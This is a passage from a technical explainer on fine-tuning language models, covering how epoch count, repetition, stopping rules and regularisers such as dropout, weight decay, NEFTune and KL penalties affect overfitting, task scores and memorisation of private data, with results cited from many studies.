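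The loss on the reference's first token has risen from −ln 0.30 = 1.20 to −ln 0.02 = 3.91, but the chance of a poor opening has dropped from 30% to 3%. The model now nearly always begins with "Blot", which leads to an answer as good as the reference.

The loss has no upper limit, so the average can rise a great deal when the model confidently predicts a different token from the reference in only a few places. A reference token with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.21 to the total before averaging. Teacher forcing makes this worse, because the model must keep predicting a reference answer it would not have written.

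Accuracy on multiple-choice tests can also improve while validation loss rises, because a model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports on a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise, but the gap between the correct option and the wrong ones kept growing, and so did its accuracy. This was pretraining, but accuracy on these tests depends on the options' relative probabilities after fine-tuning too.

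An extreme case is "hyperfitting", in which the training loss falls almost to zero. In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), validation perplexity rose from about 1 to more than 10, while the share of distinct words in the model's text rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. The model always chose its most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. Less repetition is only one part of quality, so the result is weak evidence that the text was better overall.

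A rising validation loss can still be a sign of harm, because further training can make a bad answer as probable as the good one became in the coffee-stain example.

### One attempt or a hundred

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI saw both effects in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Over 100 epochs, they tracked how many test problems it solved with a single attempt and how many it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

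When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model for several epochs, its loss on test problems soon began to rise, but its single-attempt accuracy kept improving almost throughout. The share of problems it solved within 100 attempts peaked in the first few epochs and then fell much more sharply than single-attempt accuracy ever did. They explained that the model had become overconfident, so its 100 attempts covered fewer different solutions.

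The researchers wanted varied solutions for training a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many attempts. They therefore trained the model that wrote the solutions for only two epochs, although more epochs would have improved its results on a single attempt.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found the same pattern in a newer model. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition problems, with only the final answer as the target. The table gives the share of 500 test problems it solved at least once:

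| Epoch | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves it at least once in $N$ attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

On a test with two problems, a model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 50%, however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem 10% of the time scores 10% with one attempt, but 81% with 16. Training on the usual loss made Llama more like the first model. By the end of training, it gave many of its answers a high probability, but only a small portion of those were correct.

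Easy problems contributed most to the decline. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones was already worsening results over many attempts. The decline may matter little for a chat assistant that answers once, but it matters much more if a program will search through many attempts or if reinforcement learning will follow.

### Repeating long reasoning examples

Kopiczko and colleagues asked whether a model learns more from new examples or repeated ones when the number of updates is the same. They trained three base models on examples from Dolci, the Olmo 3 data. Each example was at most 10,000 tokens long and contained a reasoning trace, the written-out thinking that leads to an answer.

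Every run in the main comparison had 51,200 updates with a batch size of one. The team trained a separate model for each combination of epochs and examples. They used the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over the full set, which, if anything, favoured the single pass.

Olmo 3 7B scored 17.7 on the 2024 AIME problems after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 42.3 after 16 epochs on 3,200 examples. The next table gives each model's average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The last column gives Olmo's training-token accuracy, the share of answer tokens in the training examples that its top prediction matches.

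| Epochs | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Olmo's training-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 78.8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 | 100.0% |
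| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0% |

Olmo stopped improving at about the point where it had memorised its training answers. Training-token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size. Qwen3 4B memorised faster. It scored best at 8 epochs, when its training-token accuracy was 96.1%, and its score had already fallen at 16, when that accuracy was 99.9%. The decline is hard to interpret because the fixed budget leaves room for only 400 examples at 128 epochs, so too little variety could be the cause as easily as too much repetition.

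Much of the improvement came from finishing. After one epoch, Olmo reached the end of its answer in only 24% of attempts and otherwise ran into the limit of 30,000 tokens. After 32 epochs it finished about 89%. A separate count for GPQA splits the two effects:

| Epochs | Attempts that finished | Finished attempts that were correct | All attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
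| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Olmo's score on GPQA tripled, but the answers it finished were no more likely to be right. Its reasoning may still have improved, because the few attempts it finished after one epoch may have been on easier questions, and with more epochs it matched that accuracy on nearly all questions. Kopiczko and colleagues did not test whether a simpler remedy, such as forcing the model to answer before the limit, would have closed the gap in scores between one epoch and more.

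Training on reasoning traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on traces with correct ones. The team sorted traces written by Qwen3 8B by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo on each group for 6,400 updates. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong traces scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 29.3 on GPQA, while the model trained on correct traces scored 37.3 and 23.4. On AIME 2025, the model trained on correct traces did slightly better, scoring 34.2 against 33.3.

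The team suggested that the wrong traces came from harder problems and were useful practice, but did not test this. A model can also learn from a trace with a wrong answer how to work through a problem and stop, which fits the results on finishing. Wrong solutions did great damage in the earlier experiment by Misra and colleagues, but those researchers had inserted errors into school mathematics and trained a much smaller model.

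The quality of the model that generated the traces mattered more as the number of updates grew. With traces from Qwen3 0.6B, Olmo's best average was 21.6 at 6,400 updates and 20.8 at 25,600. With traces from Qwen3 8B, it rose from 26.1 to 35.5 over the same increase in updates.

The advantage of repetition may not extend to shorter kinds of reasoning. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compares 64 passes over 6,000 examples with one pass over 384,000. Models that learned a compressed form of written reasoning depended more on varied data than models that learned full reasoning did. When the reasoning was left implicit, models did worse after 64 passes over the 6,000 examples than after one.

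### Repeating customers' tasks

O'Neill and colleagues studied narrower tasks, using four datasets from Baseten's customers: security, leasing, support and docs. A model had drafted each answer and revised it until it passed an evaluation designed with the customer. The team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of one task at a time for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs, with a separate run and a full learning-rate schedule for each epoch count. They repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

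Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs for both models on all four tasks. By eight epochs it was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, overfitted even faster. Scores on the customers' evaluations stayed high through eight epochs, even though validation loss rose.

The paper says in one passage that these later scores hold or rise through eight epochs, and in others that they do not improve after about two. Both descriptions rule out a general decline, but only the first allows for a benefit. Because each task was scored on 200 test conversations, the safer reading is that extra epochs brought no reliable gain. The judge used the same criteria that had shaped the training answers, so its scores measure how well a model fits the task as specified.

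Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, task and training method. The customers' evaluations did not show this decline. The steepest fall described was for Qwen3 8B with full fine-tuning on the support task, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Scores on the extraction tasks were already low and stayed flat.

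The untuned 8-billion-parameter model had scored 0.78, so two epochs had already lowered the score. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning itself rather than to extra epochs, although in the support example nearly all of it came after the second epoch. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks themselves but lowered IFEval scores about as much. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three customers' tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44 at the highest epoch count.

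The team then tested whether more data would make longer training worthwhile. With the number of example passes held constant, replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.9%. Four epochs still gave a higher loss than one or two in every case. Between one and four epochs, IFEval scores fell in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average.

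These gains from fresh data were measured in validation loss, which can worsen with repetition even when the model's answers get no worse. The team scored each new model on only 50 task examples, too few to tell whether fresh data also improved the answers.

Some of the erosion may come from a high learning rate late in training rather than from repetition. In one extra run, the team trained Qwen3 8B on the support task for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate. The validation loss was about the same as with the usual schedule (0.13 against 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39, and the task score was also lower. The team treats this single run only as an indication.

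### Why the recommendations differ

The two studies differ in nearly everything except their interest in epochs:

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Base models | Probably instruction-tuned already |
| Training answers | Reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens | Task answers, averaging about 170 to 3,000 tokens |
| Batch size | 1 | 8 or more |
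| Main measure | Correct answers on AIME and GPQA | Judge's score on the customer's task |
| Test of general ability | MMLU, a test of knowledge | IFEval |

The two studies' results conflict less than their recommendations do. In both studies, validation loss rose with repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues preferred repeated examples because accuracy improved, while O'Neill and colleagues preferred fresh ones because validation loss was lower. If Kopiczko's team had chosen by validation loss, it too would have trained for fewer epochs.

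The tests of general ability are also too different to compare. On MMLU, Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over 200 examples did less harm than one pass over larger sets with the same number of updates. But this form of MMLU only compares the probabilities of the listed options, so a model could keep its score while becoming much worse at keeping to a word limit.

An independent experiment fills part of this gap. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on long mathematical reasoning and also measured IFEval. Every run had 640 updates:

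| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, 1 epoch, batch of 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs, batch of 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, 8 epochs, batch of 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000, so the advantage of repetition does not depend on Kopiczko's batch size of one. Repetition also lowered IFEval scores less than the single pass did. But eight passes over all 20,000 examples did best, with larger batches keeping the number of updates the same. Varied data still helped, so these results give a developer who already has 20,000 good examples no reason to discard most of them.

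The starting model probably explains why IFEval scores fell in one study and not the other. O'Neill and colleagues call theirs base models, but an IFEval score of 0.78 is surprisingly high for a base model. Ren and colleagues measured 0.548 for the base version of Qwen3 8B, even though they gave credit for each instruction obeyed, while O'Neill's team required every instruction in a prompt to be obeyed. O'Neill's team probably started from the published instruction-tuned versions. Such a model can already finish an answer and has a general skill that it can lose in further training, whereas a base model has much more to gain. No one has tested this explanation directly by training both kinds of model on the same data for the same numbers of epochs.

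The starting model cannot be the whole explanation. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) took models that already followed instructions and trained them on mathematical reasoning. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples still beat one epoch on all of them. Long reasoning may take more passes to learn than a customer's short answers, but this explanation is also untested, because no study has varied only the length of the answers.

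The evidence about the learning rate is better. Ren and colleagues extended training to 16 epochs. When the rate decayed as usual, scores held steady or improved on most tests. When it was constant, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training, and when the constant rate was doubled, even mathematics scores fell. Baseten's single run agrees with these results. An epoch limit found with one schedule may therefore not hold for another.

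The number of epochs that help may also depend on how new the task is to the model. In *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks*, Fauber (2024) taught a 125-million-parameter model to turn a code for a molecule's structure into its chemical name, which the base model could not do at all. Results improved for 20 to 40 epochs before levelling off. The number of updates grew with the epochs, so this shows that the model needed a lot of training, but not that repeated examples were better than new ones.

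It is still unknown why repetition should beat new data at an equal number of updates. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities already present in the base model, but they leave the question open. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose that the chance imbalances of a small sample help a network's layers grow in a way that speeds up learning. Their evidence comes from algorithmic tasks and may not apply to instruction tuning.

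Other researchers doubt that long fine-tuning is useful. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, measured how combinations of words influence a model's predictions. They found that SFT removes noisy combinations only very briefly, then mostly adds overfitted ones. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy gains over 8 or 16 epochs, unless those gains come largely from habits such as finishing an answer.

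### When more training comes afterwards

The model that scores best after SFT may not be the best one to train further. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT and then reinforcement learning. For a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, scores after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs, but scores after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two epochs of SFT. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained for eight epochs was better than the one trained for two, but afterwards it was visibly worse.

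The likely reason is that an overconfident model produces fewer different answers for reinforcement learning to reward. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports the same problem in a 3-billion-parameter model for signal processing. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684, then rose to 0.71. Reinforcement learning gave noticeably lower accuracy when it started from the final checkpoint than from an earlier one, so the later experiments all used an intermediate checkpoint.

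Skills learned by heavy repetition may also be easier to lose. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares LoRA models that learned mathematical reasoning with and without repeated solutions, then trains them on data that teaches no mathematics. The model trained on repeated solutions lost the ability to solve many more problems than the other, especially when the later training was harsh. This happened when the later stage kept training the same LoRA adapter. A new adapter starts equally small in every model and changes both models by similar amounts, so the risk depends on whether the next developer continues with the old adapter or starts a new one.

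### Deciding when to stop

Validation loss takes the least compute to measure, and using it to decide when to stop training usually gives the earliest stopping point. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that, for models that act as agents, the loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced task completion by between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points.

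Validation loss is a better guide for other decisions. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size over one epoch, the judge generally gave higher scores to models with lower validation loss. The loss is also useful when reinforcement learning will follow. Kang and colleagues ranked SFT models by several measures and compared each ranking with the results after reinforcement learning, where a rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Ranking by single-attempt accuracy gave a correlation of 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral, while ranking by validation loss gave 0.94 and 0.90. Ranking by the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts gave 0.95 and 0.92, but that measure takes much more computation.

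A score from a reward model or judge measures what users want more closely, and OpenAI used such a score to choose its 16-epoch InstructGPT models. Scoring requires generating answers at every candidate stopping point, and the scores are noisy when the test set is small. They also reflect only the requests in the test. A team that relied on Baseten's task scores alone could have chosen eight epochs without noticing that the model had stopped following other instructions.

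Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using training-token accuracy to decide when to stop training on long reasoning. It can be measured on a small sample of the training data, and they used 200 examples. Their results suggest stopping as accuracy approaches 100% rather than when it reaches it, because Qwen3 4B's performance was already declining at 99.9%. *What Broke & Why* uses the same measure before reinforcement learning but stops sooner, once accuracy levels off. In its example, accuracy had risen from 75.4% to 93.3% by that point. Training-token accuracy measures how well a model reproduces its training examples, so it can't be used to check what else the model has forgotten.

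A test of general ability such as IFEval can detect that forgetting, but a single drop in the score is not always a reason to stop training. When Ren and colleagues trained base models on long reasoning, scores on IFEval and several other tests first fell and later recovered, often to above their starting level. The models' answers became much longer while scores were low and shorter again as scores recovered. In the run that overfitted most, the answers then started to lengthen again.

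For a model that will go straight to users, a sensible rule is to train separate runs of different lengths, discard any that fall too far on general tests, and choose the best of the rest by task score. If two are about equally good, the shorter run is preferable because it takes less compute and gives the model less opportunity to memorise. A model that will go on to reinforcement learning also needs a check on its results over many attempts.

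### Whether repetition makes private text easier to extract

The stopping point that Kopiczko and colleagues recommend affects privacy. If a model's top prediction is right at every position of a training answer, someone who enters the prompt and always takes the top token will get that answer word for word. At 32 epochs, Olmo's training-token accuracy rounded to 100.0%. The researchers did not test extraction, which would hardly matter for public reasoning traces but could matter a great deal for a company's customer records.

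*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) directly tests how the number of epochs affects memorization by giving fine-tuned models the beginning of a training example and checking whether they complete it. Models trained for more epochs completed more examples exactly. Smaller models completed more than larger ones, and longer beginnings also led to more completions. The researchers ran the same test before fine-tuning, because pretraining had already enabled the models to complete some of the examples.

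Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, varied the number of copies in the data instead. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a training set, each appearing between 1 and 50 times, and trained four small models for three epochs with LoRA. They then gave each model the text that came before a private detail and counted how often it produced the detail:

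| Copies in the data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | near 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | near 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | – | 7.7% |
| 50 | – | – | 61.7% |

Dashes mark omitted figures. Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 details at every number of copies, to rule out differences between the details as an explanation. The model revealed none of the details at one copy each, 36% at five and 98% at fifty.

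With ten copies and three epochs, the model was trained on a detail 30 times. A detail that appears once would be repeated as often in 30 epochs, but the risk might differ because the other examples would repeat too and the model would receive many more updates. The experiment shows that three epochs were fairly safe for details that appeared once, and that duplicates can make a short run much riskier than you would expect from its number of epochs.

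Gradient clipping, which limits how much each example can influence an update, delayed extraction in some models but did not reliably prevent it. With 50 copies, Llama still revealed every detail, and Gemma 3 revealed more than it did without clipping. Differentially private training, which also adds calibrated random noise, stopped all 9,600 extraction attempts. However, it made some models perform much worse. Llama's accuracy on a natural language inference test fell from 78.8% to 47.4%.

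A low loss on a private detail only roughly predicted whether a model would output it. Developers who train for many epochs on sensitive data therefore need to try extracting such details from the model themselves. Removing duplicates before training also reduces how often the model sees each detail, without reducing the number of epochs.

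## How do dropout, noise and changes to the loss limit overfitting?

Regularisers make it harder for a model to reproduce its training answers exactly, so it is more likely to learn what those answers have in common. Dropout and embedding noise disturb the network during training, while other methods change the loss. Dropout helps most when a model sees the same data many times, and weight decay has almost no effect in a short fine-tuning run. Penalties that keep a model close to its base model preserve the skills it already had, but strong ones also stop it from learning to follow instructions.

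### Residual dropout, step by step

Inside a language model, each token has a running representation, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Every layer reads this vector, computes another vector of the same length and adds it on. Residual dropout acts on the part being added. For layer $l$ with dropout rate $p$,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{m \odot f_l(h_l)}{1-p}$$

Here $h_l$ is the running representation, $f_l(h_l)$ is what the layer computes from it, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each entry of the random mask $m$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The training program draws new masks at every update.

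Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and a layer is about to add (2, −1, 0.5, 4, 1). If the mask zeroes only the fourth entry, the program divides the others by 0.8 and adds (2.5, −1.25, 0.625, 0, 1.25) instead.

At a dropout rate of $p = 0.2$, each entry survives 80% of the time and the division makes it 1.25 times its usual size, so its average is unchanged. Without the division, later layers would receive larger inputs when the model answers users than they did in training, because developers switch dropout off after training. During training, each entry still varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times its size, which is half its size at this rate.

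This noise makes memorising harder. A network can store one exact answer in a few units that work together only for that example, but dropout keeps removing some of them. Features that many examples share are trained more often and withstand dropout better. The same example also passes through a slightly different network in each epoch.

The rate can vary with depth. LIMA's model has 80 layers, and its rate rose evenly from 0 at the bottom to 0.3 at the top:

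$$p_l = 0.3 \times \frac{l-1}{79}$$

Layer 40 therefore has a rate of 0.148, and the program multiplies its surviving entries by 1.17, compared with 1.43 at the top layer. Counting one addition per layer, each entry of the running representation misses about 12 of its 80 additions. About nine of those are in the upper half, so the lower layers stay almost undisturbed. LIMA's team did not report a run without dropout, so we can't tell from its results how much the dropout contributed.

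With dropout, training adjusts many thinned-out networks, but users get the full one. To narrow this gap, *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sends each example through the network twice with different dropout masks and penalises differences between the two sets of predictions. This raised the average score of RoBERTa-large, an older language model, from 88.93 to 89.73 on eight language-understanding tasks. Each update takes roughly twice the computing. Most of the tasks only require the model to choose a label, so the result may not extend to writing long answers.

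### When dropout helps

Cobbe and colleagues tested several rates of residual dropout when fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on school mathematics. They chose 20%, the rate that OpenAI also used for InstructGPT.

OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 without dropout, so its layers had never worked with missing inputs. Introducing dropout during fine-tuning would have forced the model to adapt to it while learning from only 7,500 problems. OpenAI therefore continued pretraining the model with dropout before fine-tuning it.

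Dropout then improved results significantly across training sets of different sizes, although the paper shows the gain only in a graph. The paper mentions no control model given the extra pretraining without dropout, so part of the gain may have come from that pretraining.

The team also tried dropout on verifiers, the models that score finished solutions. A verifier that gave one score per solution overfitted, and dropout brought it up to about the level of a verifier that gave a score after every token. The token-by-token verifier had overfitted less, and dropout helped it only slightly.

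*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) had less success with dropout when it trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. It combined dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.5 with weight decay from 0 to 0.5, but the model still overfitted and its test results got worse over about five or six epochs. Unlike GPT-3, this model had already been through instruction tuning, so further training could damage the abilities it had gained there.

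The most systematic comparison concerns pretraining. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, trained T5 models either once on about 34 billion tokens or 256 times on 134 million. The table gives the accuracy with which the model filled in missing tokens in new text:

| Data | Regularisers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, 1 epoch | none | 64.5% |
| 34 billion tokens, 1 epoch | dropout | 63.6% |
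| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | none | 61.7% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | dropout | 62.9% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | dropout and DropPath | 63.0% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | dropout and label smoothing | 62.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | dropout and weight decay | training failed |

DropPath skips whole layers at random. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct token slightly below 1 and divides the rest among the other tokens. Neither helped much when added to dropout, which by itself recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost to repetition. When there was plenty of fresh data, dropout did harm because it slowed learning.

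Larger models overfitted more and needed stronger dropout. At 2.8 billion parameters, a rate of 0.1 no longer prevented a late decline, and rates of 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. In a smaller model, leaving dropout off for the first sixteenth of training sped up early progress and gave about the same final accuracy.

These numbers don't carry over directly to instruction tuning. Xue's models started from random weights and made 256 passes over their data, while a fine-tuned model starts with most of what it needs and rarely makes more than 16. Accuracy on missing tokens is also closer to validation loss than to judged quality, and those two measures often diverge after several epochs. The pattern most likely to transfer is that dropout helps when a large model repeats a small dataset and does some harm when data is plentiful. Cobbe's experiments fit that pattern.

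### Why weight decay does so little

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In AdamW, the usual optimiser, an update with learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,u$$

where $u$ is the rescaled gradient. The shrinkage depends on the learning rate as well as on the decay, and fine-tuning uses very low learning rates.

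LIMA's run used a decay of 0.1 and made about 469 updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The average rate was 0.0000055, so the total shrinkage was

$$0.1 \times 469 \times 0.0000055 \approx 0.00026$$

or about 0.03%. A weight of 0.02 would lose 0.000005. The ordinary part of each AdamW update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so over the whole run it could move the same weight by up to 0.0026, about 500 times as far.

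In pretraining, by contrast, the same decay would shrink a weight by 86% over 100,000 updates at an average learning rate of 0.0002 if the gradients didn't counteract it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay made no difference or even sped up learning over one epoch, but severely damaged ordinary language models trained for 96 epochs on a billion tokens. The failed run in Xue's table therefore probably reflects something about that run's setup.

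The usual weight decay setting may also be too low for repeated pretraining. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), a weight decay of 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting, and results improved steadily up to 0.5. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reached its lowest pretraining validation loss at 0.6.

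Fine-tuning results agree with the arithmetic. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the entropy of a tuned model's predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Entropy was 0.42 without weight decay and 0.41 with it. On a coding test with 100 attempts per problem, weight decay raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 76.6%.

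Another drawback of much stronger decay is that it would pull the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values. Developers can instead penalise the distance from the starting weights. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a penalty on the size of the weights and another on their distance from the base model. Both beat plain fine-tuning, even though all the runs used early stopping. Researchers can make these penalties as strong as they like because they are part of the loss, so their success doesn't contradict the calculation for LIMA.

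### Noise in the embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. NEFTune, a method from Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, adds random noise to these vectors during training. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, each number $x$ becomes

$$x' = x + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

The researchers set the strength $\alpha$ to 5, 10 or 15. With 256 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, $\sqrt{Ld}$ is 1,024, so at a strength of 5, each number shifts by a random amount between −0.0049 and 0.0049. In a sequence of 64 tokens, the shifts can be twice as large. The scaling keeps the overall length of the noise vector at about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, however long the sequence is.

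The noise is too weak to turn one word into another. When Jain and colleagues added it to the embeddings of 5,200 Alpaca examples, the nearest real token to each noisy vector was always the original at the strengths they used. The model therefore receives the same text with slightly different embeddings at each epoch, which makes it harder to memorize the exact answer to each input.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Alpaca for three epochs, with and without added noise, and had GPT-4 compare its answers to the AlpacaEval questions with those of an OpenAI model. They reported that noise raised the win rate from 29.79% to 64.69%. With three other training datasets, the win rate rose by between 7.5 and 9.3 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

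The model trained with noise also showed some direct evidence of less overfitting. Its loss was higher on its Alpaca training answers and slightly lower on a different instruction dataset. It also reused less of the reference wording when it answered the training prompts.

However, its answers were also nearly three times as long, at an average of 1,062 characters instead of 375, and both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval may therefore have rewarded length. Jain and colleagues replied with an experiment that made the ordinary model write more:

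| Model trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.36% | 375 |
| Ordinary, forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| Ordinary, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 61.99% | 1,058 |

Forcing the model to keep writing helped little, so length alone does not explain the gain. But asking a model trained without noise for a fuller answer closed more than half of the gap to NEFTune, even though its answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Much of the benefit could therefore come from a tendency to give more detail, which training on Alpaca's very short answers weakens.

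The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves without knowing which model had written each. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 cases, the ordinary model's in 30, and neither in 22. Leaving out ties, they chose NEFTune 74.6% of the time, so GPT-4 exaggerated its advantage by giving it 92.8% on the same comparison. The team also used the test itself to choose the strength of the noise, reporting whichever of the three values scored best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as judge.

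Later results are much more modest. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* tested NEFTune on seven datasets with Llama 2 7B. The win rate on the original AlpacaEval rose on six of them and fell on LIMA's data, with an average gain of about 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose on four and fell on three. In the 2024 study of diversity, NEFTune hardly changed the entropy of the model's predictions or its coding results over 100 attempts.

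IFEval is a useful check because a program verifies whether answers follow its rules and gives no credit for length alone. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model for ten epochs. NEFTune raised its IFEval score from 58.8 to 65.6, but its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 24.3 to 19.7. The method seems to help some models follow instructions, but the 35-point jump on Alpaca was exceptional.

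### Training on the instruction as well as the answer

The usual loss counts only the answer's tokens, which can leave very little to learn from. In one dataset used in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, the average instruction has 217 tokens and the average answer has 8. Masking the instruction removes about 96% of the tokens from the loss, and training for several epochs repeatedly fits the model to the same few answer tokens. Adding the instruction's tokens to the loss gives the model a broader task, closer to pretraining.

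This helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. On the dataset with 8-token answers, the win rate on the original AlpacaEval rose from 4.42% to 9.78%. On LIMA's data, where answers are about ten times as long as instructions, it stayed at about 33%. In samples of different sizes from a larger dataset, all with the same ratio of instruction to answer length, the gain was larger for smaller samples.

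With the modified loss, the average score across 18 standard tasks was 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than with the usual loss for each of the seven training datasets. Most of this gain came from a smaller drop in performance after tuning. The untuned model averaged 49.32, and only the model trained on LIMA's data scored higher, at 49.60.

To look for overfitting, the team had each model answer its own training prompts and measured the overlap with the reference answers using BLEU scores. Training on the instruction lowered the overlap on every dataset, from 60.96 to 53.94 in the clearest case and from 18.15 to 17.30 on LIMA's data. Lower overlap could mean that the model had learned less, but the loss on new data also improved. With LIMA's examples, training on the instruction raised the average loss on the training answers from 1.37 to 1.45 and lowered it on answers from another dataset from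 1.32 to 1.17.

The evidence is good enough to justify trying this on a small dataset with short answers. It is less relevant to current reasoning data, whose answers can be thousands of tokens long.

### Penalising distance from the base model

Another way to limit overfitting is to penalise a model when its predictions move away from those of its base model. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$, it is

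$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. If there are only two possible tokens, and the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 where the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.83. A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the usual loss at every position.

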